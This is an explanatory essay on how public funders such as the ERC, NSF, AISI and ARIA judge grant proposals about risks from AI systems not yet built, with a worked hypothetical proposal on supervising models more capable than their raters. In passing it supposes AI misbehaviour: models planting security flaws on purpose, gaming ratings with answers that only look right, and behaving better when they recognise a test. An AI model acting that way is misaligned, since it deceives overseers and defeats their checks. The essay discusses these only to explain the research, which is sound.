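# How public science funders judge proposals about risks from AI systems not yet built

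## Research on dangers from AI systems that do not exist yet, and who funds it

Public science funders spend government money on research, mostly through competitive grants. Some of that money now goes to research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that nobody has built yet. Much of the research on these future systems is in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, funds such research. AISI argues in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that this work should start early because methods that work on today's models may stop working as systems become more capable and act more on their own.

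These proposals are hard to judge because they deal with possible harms from technology that nobody has built or released when the researcher applies. A reviewer cannot inspect the harm or test the proposed remedy on the technology itself.

AISI opened its fund for this research, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, and new partners later brought the total to £27 million. Transformer's article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the opening sum with two others. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field and the news site's main backer, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight the year before. Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had committed £59 million to a single programme, Safeguarded AI. On these figures, public money is now a substantial part of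 the field's funding.

### How a public grant works

For most public grants, the funder first publishes a call that sets out the scope, rules and criteria, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) calls a "solicitation". Applicants choose their own topic in an open competition, while the funder chooses it in a targeted call. A researcher, backed by a university or another institution, then writes a proposal describing the question, method, staff and cost. NSF allows at least 90 days for this.

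The funder's staff check that the proposal fits the call and follows the rules. If it does, it goes to reviewers, specialists who mostly work outside the funder. *What happens after you submit your proposal*, from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes the next stage at one of UKRI's seven research councils. The reviewers comment on the proposal and grade it, the applicant may respond, and a panel receives the proposal, the reviews and any response.

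A panel is a group of outside experts who discuss and rank proposals together. The panel compares applications with one another, which the first reviewers do not usually do, as UKRI's *How we make decisions* explains. The funder then decides (NSF tries to give an answer within six months) and monitors the work it funds. AISI's monitoring is fairly strict for its Challenge Fund, a scheme for projects of up to £200,000. According to AISI's *Grants*, the institute holds regular progress meetings and normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on their milestones.

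Doubt about a hypothetical hazard can stop a proposal at any of these points. The wording of a call for proposals may exclude the subject before anyone applies. A reviewer may mark the proposal down as speculative, or a panel may prefer a competing proposal about a danger already in the news. Even after the award, a milestone set for one generation of models may make little sense for the next.

### Three things that may be hypothetical

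A proposal about future AI usually depends on three claims: that somebody will build a certain system, that the system would cause a certain harm, and that a certain remedy would prevent it. AISI touches on all three in its introduction to the Alignment Project. It describes "transformative" AI as future models more powerful than any that exist today, and warns that people may be unable to fully understand or control such systems. It also calls present methods of training and control "likely insufficient" for them, so a remedy still has to be found.

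Reviewers can doubt any one of these claims and accept the other two. For example, a proposal might describe an alarm that alerts engineers when an AI system in sole charge of a national electricity grid starts to behave strangely. A reviewer may think that no government will ever let an AI system run its grid alone, but still agree that a fault in such a system would black out cities and that the alarm would sound in time.

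Someone may fully expect companies to let AI write nearly all their software, yet not believe that a model would plant a security flaw on purpose. A tool for finding planted flaws could still work, and researchers can test it by planting the flaws themselves.

A funder may doubt one remedy and still pay for research into others. In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF treated research on the safety of systems that learn from data as urgent because such systems were entering medicine, finance and criminal justice. In the same call, it conceded that proving a learning component safe for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible".

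The three claims form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a reviewer gives the system an even chance of ever existing, the harm one chance in five if the system exists, and the remedy three chances in ten of working if both come about. By those figures the remedy has a chance of

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03

of ever averting the harm, or 3 per cent. A reviewer who reports only the 3 per cent has hidden which link is weak. More importantly, the figure is not the project's feasibility, which is the chance that the researchers will carry out the work and answer their question. In the case of the planted flaws that chance might be 90 per cent, because the test gives a result whether or not any model ever plants one.

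Whether a project is sound does not depend on how likely the hazard it studies is. Dam engineers test spillways against floods that they expect once in ten thousand years, and nobody calls those tests unsound because the floods are improbable. The comparison somewhat favors AI research, because engineers know what a flood consists of, while nobody knows how a future AI system will be designed.

The likelihood of the hazard affects whether answering the research question is worth the money. A funder that pays for work on a remote danger has less left for a near one. But uncertainty about the danger can also be a reason to fund the work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research and advises the Alignment Project, argues on AISI's site that technical research can clarify how severe the risks are as well as reduce them. He has an obvious interest in the field's growth,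 but the argument holds regardless, because a study showing that a feared harm was very improbable would be useful to any government about to spend money on preventing it.

### Four funders

The European Research Council (ERC) funds research in every field and expects to spend about €2.7 billion through its main calls for 2027, none of which is reserved for AI. Its nearest American counterpart is the National Science Foundation (NSF). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a younger agency, describes its purpose as breakthroughs that may take a decade to show their effect.

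| Funder | Mission | Who chooses the topic | Who makes the final decision | Typical grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC | Support excellent research at the frontiers of knowledge | The applicant | Panels rank proposals; the ERC funds them in that order | Up to €1.5m, €2m or €2.5m over five years, depending on the scheme |
| NSF | Promote the progress of science, and national health, prosperity, welfare and defence | The applicant in open competitions, NSF in targeted calls | The division director, with final sign-off by the Chief Science Officer | About $1m in the 2023 AI safety round |
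| AISI, with UKRI (Alignment Project) | Speed up research on AI alignment | AISI sets the questions, applicants choose how to tackle them | AISI, after expert reviewers and a moderation board assess full proposals | £50,000 to £1m |
| ARIA | Unlock scientific and technological breakthroughs | The programme director, an ARIA employee | The chief executive, on the programme director's recommendation | No standard size |

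The grant sizes in the table are not strictly comparable, because the ERC publishes ceilings while the NSF figure is an average. Mallon, writing for a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that NSF divided $10.9 million among 11 projects in the first round of its AI safety programme. AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the range in the table and a total of over £27 million for over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. ARIA's awards vary most. It planned to spread £50 million across roughly 20 teams in a programme on aircraft-like platforms that stay aloft for long periods, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Within ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it intended to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, but it changed strategy and cancelled that part.

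Who makes the final decision at NSF has changed recently and may change again. Division directors, who are career civil servants, have generally made it, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). By December 2025, the Chief Science Officer also had to sign award recommendations, which NSF (2025) told its staff was a way to comply with a presidential order on grant oversight. In the summer of 2026, NSF proposed having a political appointee approve every award. Koizumi (2026), a former White House science official who now advises an advocacy group, attacked the plan in *Research at Risk* for replacing merit review with political review. In November, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF had backed away from the plan, which was meant to follow a government-wide proposal from OMB, the White House budget office.

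### An example proposal

A hypothetical application illustrates the reviewers' difficulty. A university team asks for about 1 million euros, dollars or pounds (depending on the funder) over three years to develop a way for people to check the work of AI systems more capable than they are. People who rate a model's answers need to be able to tell good ones from bad ones. The team worries that once a model is more capable than its raters, it can get high ratings for answers that only look right.

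The team cannot test its method on systems far beyond human ability, so it uses today's models to recreate a smaller gap in ability between an AI and its supervisor. A strong model represents the future AI, and a weaker model, or a student without training in the subject, represents the people who must supervise it. The strong model is a stand-in system, meaning an existing system that researchers study because they think it resembles a future one in the respect that matters, which in this proposal is being more capable than its supervisor.

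The main experiment could run like this. The strong model solves several hundred problems in programming and law to which the researchers already hold reliable answers. The weak supervisor accepts or rejects each solution, at first without help. It then judges a fresh set with the team's method, in which the strong model must break its solution into small steps while a second copy of the same model earns a reward for pointing out a faulty one. Qualified experts judge the solutions too, and their score marks the best result that the team can hope for. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the method closes:

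(score with the method − score without it) ÷ (experts' score − score without it)

If the weak supervisor judges 60 per cent of the solutions correctly alone and 80 per cent with the method, and the experts judge 90 per cent correctly, the method has closed two thirds of the gap (20 of 30 points). The team then repeats the experiment with weaker and weaker supervisors to see whether the method still closes as much of the gap.

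A reviewer can already check much of this, including whether the reference answers are reliable, whether the comparison with the unaided supervisor is fair, and whether the team has access to the models, enough money for computing, and experience with this kind of experiment. The reviewer can also use the formula to decide what would count as failure, since a method that closes none of the gap has failed.

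The reviewer has to judge other parts of the proposal by the arguments for them. The experiment measures gaps between today's models and their supervisors, but the team wants to draw a conclusion about a larger gap than any it has measured. The team also assumes that a later system will respond to checking much as the present one does, although a more capable system might recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards. AISI's remark that today's methods may not hold up tomorrow is therefore a reason both to fund the example proposal and to distrust its test.

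Even the system in the example is only partly hypothetical. Models already outperform most people at some tasks, and supervisors already struggle to check their work on those tasks. The reviewer has to imagine a system with that advantage across most kinds of work, so people who expect such systems and people who doubt them can still agree on much about the experiment itself.

Real proposals are fairly similar to the invented one. One of AISI's 60 awards went to Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. One component of its system proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. But LawZero is designing a new system, while the team in the example wants a way to supervise systems that others build.

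The budget fits some of the four funders better than others. The ERC lowers its ceilings proportionally for projects shorter than five years, so a three-year project can have at most €900,000 under a Starting Grant, unless it qualifies for additional funding, and €1.2 million under a Consolidator Grant, which is for researchers somewhat further into their careers. In NSF's 2023 call, the proposal would have counted as one of the larger projects, because the smaller kind stopped at $800,000. At AISI, it would have been at the very top of the funding range. NSF's last deadline under that call passed in January 2024. AISI's Alignment Project is closed, and AISI says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. ARIA is currently looking for security software with machine-checked proofs, not this kind of project. The ERC still takes such proposals, and its next deadline for Consolidator Grants is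 12 January 2027.

### What outsiders can see

Most reviews and rejected proposals are confidential, though applicants can often see the reviews of their own proposals. The ERC sends them the panel's comment and every expert's individual assessment. NSF sends them the reviews without the reviewers' names, but it withholds anything that would identify another pending or declined proposal, and nobody else receives the file. ARIA discloses less. According to its guide to project selection, ARIA (2024), its outside reviewers sign confidentiality agreements. ARIA gives unsuccessful applicants no feedback, but it publishes the names of those it funds.

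AISI has published the list of its 60 successful projects, which shows what sort of speculative work a public funder will support. The more than 700 other applications to the same round are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether proposals about distant systems fail more often than proposals about present ones, or whether reviewers who rejected them doubted the system, the harm, the remedy or the team.

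The evidence therefore consists of rules, calls, award lists, officials' accounts of their own decisions, and studies of peer review in general. Rules show what reviewers should do, but the published versions can be out of date. NSF's guide for applicants still mentions at least three outside reviewers in most cases, although NSF told its staff in December 2025 that two reviews would be enough. Officials know how a decision was made, but they also have to defend it. The studies of peer review compare many proposals and reviewers, which no single funder's documents can do, but few of those proposals were related to AI.

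## How calls and proposals describe future AI

The terms a funder uses for future AI affect how much an applicant has to assume. Calls may cover anything from software that hospitals already use to a machine that could do almost any job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), at the far end of this range, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. "Transformative AI" is a looser term for systems powerful enough to change society on a large scale.

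NSF, AISI and ARIA all described the research they wanted without using the term "AGI".

### The wording of three calls

NSF stayed closest to existing AI. Its 2023 call asked for research on "learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with machine-learning components. A scanner that flags tumours or a self-driving car would count. NSF also included general systems that others later adapt to many uses, a description that fits the large models behind chatbots.

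One of the less ordinary harms on NSF's list was "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, an AI system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might do so by removing every patient who misses a phone call, when the hospital wanted patients treated sooner. Alignment researchers fear this kind of failure from much more capable systems, but they could have applied to NSF without mentioning such systems.

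NSF also wanted protection against "unknown unknowns", hazards nobody has thought of, and suggested better monitoring for them, including after a system enters use. The example proposal, by contrast, concerns a hazard its team can already name.

AISI looked further ahead in its 2025 call for the Alignment Project. The call defined transformative AI as any model more powerful than those available at the time. Taken literally, this would include the next record-breaking model, and several models have since met the definition. AISI clearly had something bigger in mind, as it wrote of systems that could "revolutionise the world", but it set no threshold that reviewers could use to decide whether a proposal dealt with the right kind of system.

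*Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets two research goals, neither of which refers to a level of ability. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to, and the second is to design systems that do not try. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first had 500 words to explain their problem, its relevance and their solution. AISI assessed these outlines for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, but did not ask how likely transformative AI was. It had already decided that the danger deserved research, partly because small experiments had shown signs that advanced AI could undermine the objectives people give it.

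ARIA went furthest in describing future AI. In the first call of its Safeguarded AI programme, from April 2024, ARIA imagined "human-level AIs" that help people build mathematical models of the world. It also considered futures in which AI is so capable that humanity might "lose control of the future". The term "transformative AI" appears in that call only in the title of the wider research area. But in the programme's founding thesis, its director, David Dalrymple, promised that if all three planned demonstrations succeeded, ARIA would have found "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

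The proposed path relied on a numerical guarantee. Before an AI system went into service, a computer would check a proof that its chance of causing a defined harm stayed below a set limit under every plausible starting condition. ARIA compared this on its programme page with what people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The comparison is generous, since aviation regulators can draw on the records of millions of flights. A proof about a future AI system is only as good as the mathematical model of its surroundings, so Dalrymple wanted human experts to audit the models.

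In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple also models two rivals choosing between mainstream AI, with a 50 per cent chance of an accident, and a safer design, with a 0.6 per cent chance. He chose 50 per cent as the least confident figure available, not as a forecast, and his conclusion is sensitive to it. If an accident is unlikely enough, each rival gains by racing ahead whatever the other does, and if it is likely enough, neither does.

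Applicants did not have to defend any of this. The call was for theory. Each team had to choose a mathematical problem that the programme might well need to solve, define it by formal criteria and compare two or three approaches. ARIA wanted problems that "seem tractable (albeit perhaps speculative or with ambitious stretch goals)". A mathematician could win a grant for work on the logic of probability without believing that AI will ever threaten anyone. ARIA has since revised the thesis and now describes its goal as guarantees for the code, control systems and models that AI produces.

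| Call | Term for the AI | Harm that the funder had in mind | What the applicant had to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | "Learning-enabled systems" | Failures in medicine, finance, criminal justice and similar fields, including unforeseen ones | A precise safety property, the reason it is critical, and a way to test it |
| ARIA, 2024 | "Human-level AIs" | Humanity loses control of the future | A tractable mathematical problem that the programme might need to solve |
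| AISI, 2025 | "Transformative AI" | Systems that people cannot fully understand or control | A well-defined problem relevant to AISI's goals, and a realistic plan |

ARIA made the boldest predictions about future AI but asked applicants to prove the least about them. It had already taken a position on the danger, so applicants could concentrate on the mathematics. NSF described the most familiar systems and required each applicant to explain why the safety property mattered to the system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan tests of it. ERC applicants choose their own topics and have to make the whole case themselves.

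### A European grant on speculative catastrophes

Nick Bostrom is an Oxford philosopher known for *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability. He entered the European Research Council's 2014 competition for Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers. In August 2015, the Oxford Martin School, home to his Future of Humanity Institute, announced that he had won a grant for a project called UnPrEDICT (*€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*, 2015).

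Bostrom described the hazard cautiously in his abstract on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds. He wrote that "it has been claimed" that technologies such as geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), biotechnology or machine intelligence could have catastrophic effects on civilisation or the biosphere. He did not say whether he agreed, and he did not mention AGI.

The project challenged the precautionary principle, the rule that society should guard against a serious harm before the science is settled. Bostrom found two faults in it. The principle calls for further investigation, which can itself be dangerous, as when virologists make a virus more infectious to study it. It also ignores moral uncertainty. Many decisions depend less on the remaining scientific questions than on what the present generation owes to later ones, or on whether nature has value in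 itself.

He proposed to replace or supplement the principle with a better method based on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The first part of the project dealt with moral uncertainty and borrowed from voting theory. Roughly, a person torn between several moral views can treat them as voters and look for a fair way to combine their votes. The second part dealt with ignorance about facts, including a bias known as the anthropic shadow. People can only look back on a history they survived, so some catastrophes may seem rarer than they are. Finally, the team would derive practical principles from three case studies, covering geoengineering, biotechnology that could also be used as a weapon, and automation and machine intelligence.

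The ERC's reviewers could support Bostrom's proposal even if they thought a machine catastrophe very unlikely, because they could still agree that governments hear such claims and need a sound way to respond. But no experiment can show that one rule for decisions about unprecedented events is better than another, so reviewers had to judge the project by the quality of its arguments, as they would most philosophy.

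CORDIS lists 14 publications from the *Uncertainty and Precaution* project: ten journal articles, a book chapter and three works that the authors or their institute published themselves. Four have AI in the title. In one of these, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of services for particular tasks, questioning the common picture of AGI as a single agent with its own goals. *The Windfall Clause* was about sharing the profits if AI makes a company extremely rich. The best-known publication is probably Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the possibility that some future invention will devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing misuse. Other publications dealt with the natural rate of human extinction, the risks of publishing biological research, and decision theory.

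In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which runs to March 2021, a study of information hazards (harm from spreading true information) replaces the one on geoengineering. The team still expected to produce a computer model of how different rules for decisions about new technology would affect society, but none of the 14 titles refers to one. The published work does more to explore the case studies than to deliver the replacement for the precautionary principle that Bostrom had proposed.

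The Oxford Martin School gave the project's full name as "Uncertainty and Precaution: Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats". CORDIS has "Environmental" instead of "Ethical", which leaves the acronym unchanged.

### The dispute over naming AGI

Bostrom avoided the term AGI, but other applicants have to decide whether to name it as the system they are preparing for. The main reason to name it is AISI's worry that present methods will fail on later systems, in which case a project aimed only at present models could meet all its targets and be useless a few years later. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned, highly capable systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control".

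On today's easier tasks, an attentive person with no special help may catch as many errors as the elaborate method in the example proposal, at far lower cost. A funder that compared the two on present results would choose the cheaper check, although it will probably fail first as models become more capable than their supervisors. Describing the future system explains why the expensive method might deserve funding. It also explains why the team wants to repeat its experiment with weaker and weaker supervisors, which would otherwise look pointless.

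Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA contains a related argument. Testers put a limited set of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. They learn something definite if they find a problem, but if they find none, they still know little about questions outside the set or about the programs that users will build around the model. But this is true of models already in use, so it supports developing better methods whether or not anyone builds AGI.

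Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against the term "AGI" in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They collected 19 accounts of AGI and related ideas, which differ widely. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to press reports, though, it agreed with Microsoft on a different test, based on whether its systems could generate $100 billion in profits. Another definition requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A test named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an average American home and make a cup of coffee. A program without a body could meet the cognitive-skills definition but fail the coffee test. Two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that AGI had already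 arrived.

Reviewers may therefore agree that research on AGI is important while imagining different machines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this an "illusion of consensus". They also argue that a vague goal leads to bad science, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it.

Suppose the team in the example proposal promises a method that "helps to control AGI". The team could report success if the method closes two thirds of the gap between the weak supervisor and the experts, and a promising start if it closes one third. The claim becomes testable only if the team says beforehand which result would count against it.

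But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are mainly criticising people who want to build AGI, while the team in the example wants to guard against a danger from it. Their complaint about vagueness applies to both, but their complaint that pursuing AGI takes up too much of the field's computing power applies mostly to the builders. They also concede that better definitions might avoid some of the problems, and cite researchers who rate AI systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. They still prefer to drop AGI as a goal, because they want the field to have many specific goals and think the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

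Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* gives "safety" as an example of a term loose enough for groups with different concerns to work together under it. An American executive order on AI used the word for issues ranging from civil rights to biosecurity. Such a broad term may help a government start a programme, but a reviewer who has to tell success from failure needs something more exact.

Another objection is that AGI draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that equating AI safety with threats to humanity's survival may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt those threats against safety measures in general. On a grant panel, a reviewer who finds AGI far-fetched might reject a good method for the same reason.

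To find out what the field studies, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023 and followed the citations of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 results and sorted them by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as wrongly labelled examples that cause a model to make errors. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including the questions closest to worries about AGI: whether an AI system would let people correct it and what it might do if it could change its own code.

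The search method explains some of this pattern. One of the main keywords was "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. As Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, they also left out most preprints and the online forums where some communities discuss AI safety, so they probably undercounted work on future systems. The review is good evidence that AI safety is broader than AGI, but it does not measure whether research on AGI takes money from anything else.

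The evidence for such crowding out is fairly thin. The 2023 letter *AI safety on whose terms?* criticizes big AI companies for reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products, but the investment need not have caused the cuts.

Whether proposals about AGI crowd out research on existing systems depends on the public funding scheme. At the ERC, a proposal about AGI can displace one about biased hiring software if the same panel considers both. The Alignment Project was only for alignment and control research, so a study of hiring software was probably ineligible. Any crowding out there happened earlier, when the government decided how to divide its research budget.

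Some critics are more concerned with where ideas about AGI come from. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the community that grew up around effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and fears for humanity's survival. They examined its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, which they argue hold the community together. They also argue that the community's moral convictions have merged with its claims about the world. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, goes to work on language models, and then notices how much influence the same community has on companies, universities and governments.

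A belief that spreads through clubs and prizes may still be true. Ahmed and colleagues did not study rival communities in depth, and those presumably have forums and convictions of their own. Their account is most useful as a reason for outside scrutiny. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar concern that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A public competition can restore some outside scrutiny if it attracts newcomers. AISI tried to attract them by inviting researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

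Both sides could accept a broader definition of the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Research on AGI and research on biased hiring software would both qualify. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh similarly wants the field to keep considering unlikely catastrophes but give priority to risks that people can already measure.

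The case for research on future systems is stronger than the case for using the term "AGI". The team in the example can say directly which features of a future model worry it, and a reviewer can then ask how well the experiment reproduces those features.

### Three openings for the example proposal

The team could begin with present systems by writing, "People already use AI to write code and legal documents that they cannot check. We will help them find its mistakes." It then has to show that users miss errors in the work of current models and that its method helps them find more. The main experiment can provide most of this evidence. If the weak supervisor's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the method works on the test problems.

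This is the easiest opening to defend and would have suited NSF's 2023 call best. But the models in the experiment will probably be obsolete before the three years are over, and a reviewer may ask why the companies that sell them should not pay for the work. This opening also removes most of the reason for the tests with weaker and weaker supervisors.

A second version describes future models without mentioning AGI: "Future models will be further ahead of their supervisors than today's are. We will measure whether our method still works as the gap grows." With this wording, the team has to justify its stand-in system and show that the size of the gap matters more than other differences between present and future AI. The team should also say in advance what would count as failure.

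For example, the team might replace the original supervisor with one who only guesses and is right 50 per cent of the time. The gap to the experts' 90 per cent would then grow from 30 points to 40. If the method raises the new supervisor's score to 74 per cent, it has closed 24 of the 40 points, or 60 per cent of the gap, which is only a little less than before. If the score rises only to 58 per cent, the method has closed a fifth of the gap and is failing in the conditions where the team hoped to rely on it. Either result would be useful to a funder, although neither would prove how well the method works on a much larger gap.

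The boldest opening would be "AGI will outperform people at most intellectual work. Our method will keep it under human control." The team would then have to choose a definition of AGI and argue that somebody will build it. It could cite surveys of AI researchers, though these only record opinions. It would also have to show that results from programming and law carry over to most other intellectual work, including fields without reliable reference answers. Finally, it would have to explain why catching wrong answers amounts to control, since a system could answer every question correctly and still cause harm.

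The experiment is the same in all three versions, but in the last one it supports only a small part of the claim. A reviewer who likes the method could still reject the proposal for promising too much, and none of the three calls required such a promise. The second opening would have suited AISI's call well. The team could still mention AGI in that opening as the reason for its interest, as long as it did not promise to control AGI.

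## Who reviews the proposals

Reviewers can disagree about whether a proposal is sound or fanciful, so a team's chances depend partly on who reads it. The ERC sends each proposal to a panel that covers a whole discipline. NSF and UKRI staff look for reviewers who suit each proposal, and ARIA's programme directors read proposals alongside outside experts.

### Choosing a panel at the ERC

An ERC applicant chooses one of 28 review panels and may name a second. Eleven cover the physical sciences and engineering, nine the life sciences, and eight the social sciences and humanities, according to ERC's *StG2025 panel members*. None is devoted to AI safety, and the term does not appear among the subjects in ERC's *Panel structure 2024 calls*. A team proposing AI safety research therefore has to decide which discipline its project belongs to.

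| Panel | Relevant subjects | A proposal that could go there |
|---|---|---|
| PE6 Computer Science and Informatics | AI, machine learning, formal methods | The example proposal |
| PE7 Systems and Communication Engineering | Control engineering, robotics | An emergency stop for self-directed robots |
| SH1 Individuals, Markets and Organisations | Game theory, decision theory | A model of companies racing to build powerful AI |
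| SH2 Institutions, Governance and Legal Systems | International relations, political philosophy | A study of possible treaties on advanced AI |
| SH3 The Social World and Its Interactions | Social studies of science and technology | A study of how researchers come to believe in the danger |
| SH4 The Human Mind and Its Complexity | Reasoning and decision-making | An experiment on how people check an AI's answers |
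| SH5 Texts and Concepts | Ethics, philosophy of science, logic | A theory of how to act on speculative warnings, like Bostrom's |

The example proposal fits PE6 best. The team could name SH4 as its second panel, because the experiment depends on how well people judge work they only partly understand.

The European Research Council (ERC) lists 14 subjects under computer science, including computer graphics, databases and quantum computing. One of its chemistry panels for the 2025 Starting Grants had 16 members, so a computer science panel of that size would have about one member per subject. The ERC tells panel members that each of them represents an important area of research (ERC, 2025). A team proposing work on risks from future AI systems will probably have a few readers who know machine learning well, but may have none who work on supervising very capable models.

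Philosophers face an even more varied panel. The ERC used to divide philosophy between panels SH4 and SH5, but moved all of it to SH5 for the 2024 calls (ERC, *Panel structure rationale 2024*, 2023). A philosopher with a project like Bostrom's now competes with specialists in ancient literature and old manuscripts.

The ERC divides each call's budget among the panels in proportion to the sums their applicants request. This keeps the odds of success fairly similar, so applicants gain little by looking for a less popular panel. If a proposal has gone to the wrong panel, the chairs of the two panels can agree to move it. A panel can also ask members of other panels for extra reviews.

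The ERC's Scientific Council, which sets its rules for peer review, proposes the panel members. According to ERC (2024), the Council can take suggestions from existing panels and from staff, and it tries to balance expertise with gender, geography and regular turnover. At least three reviewers assess each proposal, or two if the ERC receives far too many applications.

In the first round, the reviewers act as generalists and read only a five-page account of the project, along with the applicant's CV and track record. Each panel keeps up to 44 proposals for the second round. The panel may bring in unpaid outside specialists only at that stage, and its chair selects them for their knowledge of the subject. The generalists may therefore reject a proposal before it reaches a specialist who could explain why a strange-sounding danger deserves study.

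ERC applicants may name up to three people they do not want as reviewers. The ERC accepts reasons such as direct scientific rivalry or professional hostility. A reviewer's general view that AGI is nonsense would probably not be enough, though a bitter public argument with the applicant might be. Applicants must name these people when they submit the proposal, before the ERC publishes the panel for that call.

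Excluding three reviewers makes little difference in a large field. But perhaps only a dozen people have worked on a method close to the one in the example proposal, so the team could exclude a quarter of them. The ERC can refuse a request to exclude reviewers if granting it would leave the ERC unable to evaluate the proposal.

### Reviewers chosen by staff

An NSF employee called a programme officer picks the reviewers and later recommends which proposals to fund. For its 2023 AI safety call, NSF expected to have three to ten outside experts review most proposals. The experts could write separate reviews, meet as a panel or do both. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people to avoid, but the programme officer did not have to follow these requests.

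NSF has regarded two reviews as enough since December 2025. A programme officer could send the example proposal to a specialist in AI supervision and to someone who tests aircraft software. If one of two reviewers rejects the whole idea of AI more capable than people, half the outside advice is negative before anyone has looked closely at the experiment. The same person would have far less influence among ten reviewers.

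In the UK, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the UKRI council responsible for computer science. UKRI explains that EPSRC's portfolio managers normally approach at least four reviewers for each proposal and prefer members of a standing pool called the Peer Review College. Software suggests names, but the managers make the final choice. They may also look for reviewers in the proposal's references, as long as those people have not worked with the team. Applicants cannot nominate reviewers in UKRI's new application system.

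If a project crosses disciplines, the portfolio manager estimates how much of it belongs to each and divides the reviewers accordingly. If the manager considers the example proposal two thirds machine learning and one third psychology, six reviewers might include four computer scientists and two psychologists. However, EPSRC prefers reviewers who work across both fields.

EPSRC rejects a proposal if most of its written reviews are unfavourable. Otherwise, the proposal goes to a panel, where three members introduce it, according to EPSRC's *Panel member selection and participant roles*. A generalist leads the discussion, the member with the closest expertise, who may not specialise in the proposal's topic, adds to it, and another generalist compares the proposal with others in related areas.

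The panel may not review the proposal again. UKRI explains that the panel could otherwise raise new objections that the applicant had no chance to answer. But if all the written reviewers have accepted a doubtful assumption about future AI, this rule leaves the panel little room to challenge it.

In May 2023, UKRI launched a £65 million pilot scheme with a different review procedure, for projects that had to combine disciplines from more than one research council. It later assessed the scheme in *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (2026). Three reviewers scored each outline, and the chairs looked again at any outline with widely differing scores (UKRI, 2023). That second look could save the example proposal if two reviewers admired the experiment and the third marked it down for taking superhuman AI seriously.

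UKRI is changing how it finds reviewers. In September 2026, it announced new assessment methods meant to speed up decisions and deal with the effects of generative AI. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, traces the changes to a promise of much faster decisions by 2031 and to intense competition for grants. Salmon points to tighter budgets as a reason for the large number of applications, as well as AI, which some people blame because it makes applications easier to write.

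*Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy* (Couch, 2026) lists interviews and distributed peer review among the new methods. In distributed peer review, applicants assess one another's applications. Researchers who want time on the UK's public AI supercomputers already have to do this. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* requires each applicant to agree to review up to five other applications within three or four weeks. These reviewers probably know the field, but they are competing for time on the same computers. The ERC avoids this conflict by barring panel members from applying to the competition they judge.

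The organisers of one UKRI-funded competition for cybersecurity research used AI to screen applications. It removed half of them before anyone had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported. After a backlash, the organiser, CRANE, agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). In such a competition, an AI system would have screened the example team's proposal to study how people can check AI systems, and people would have read it only if it passed.

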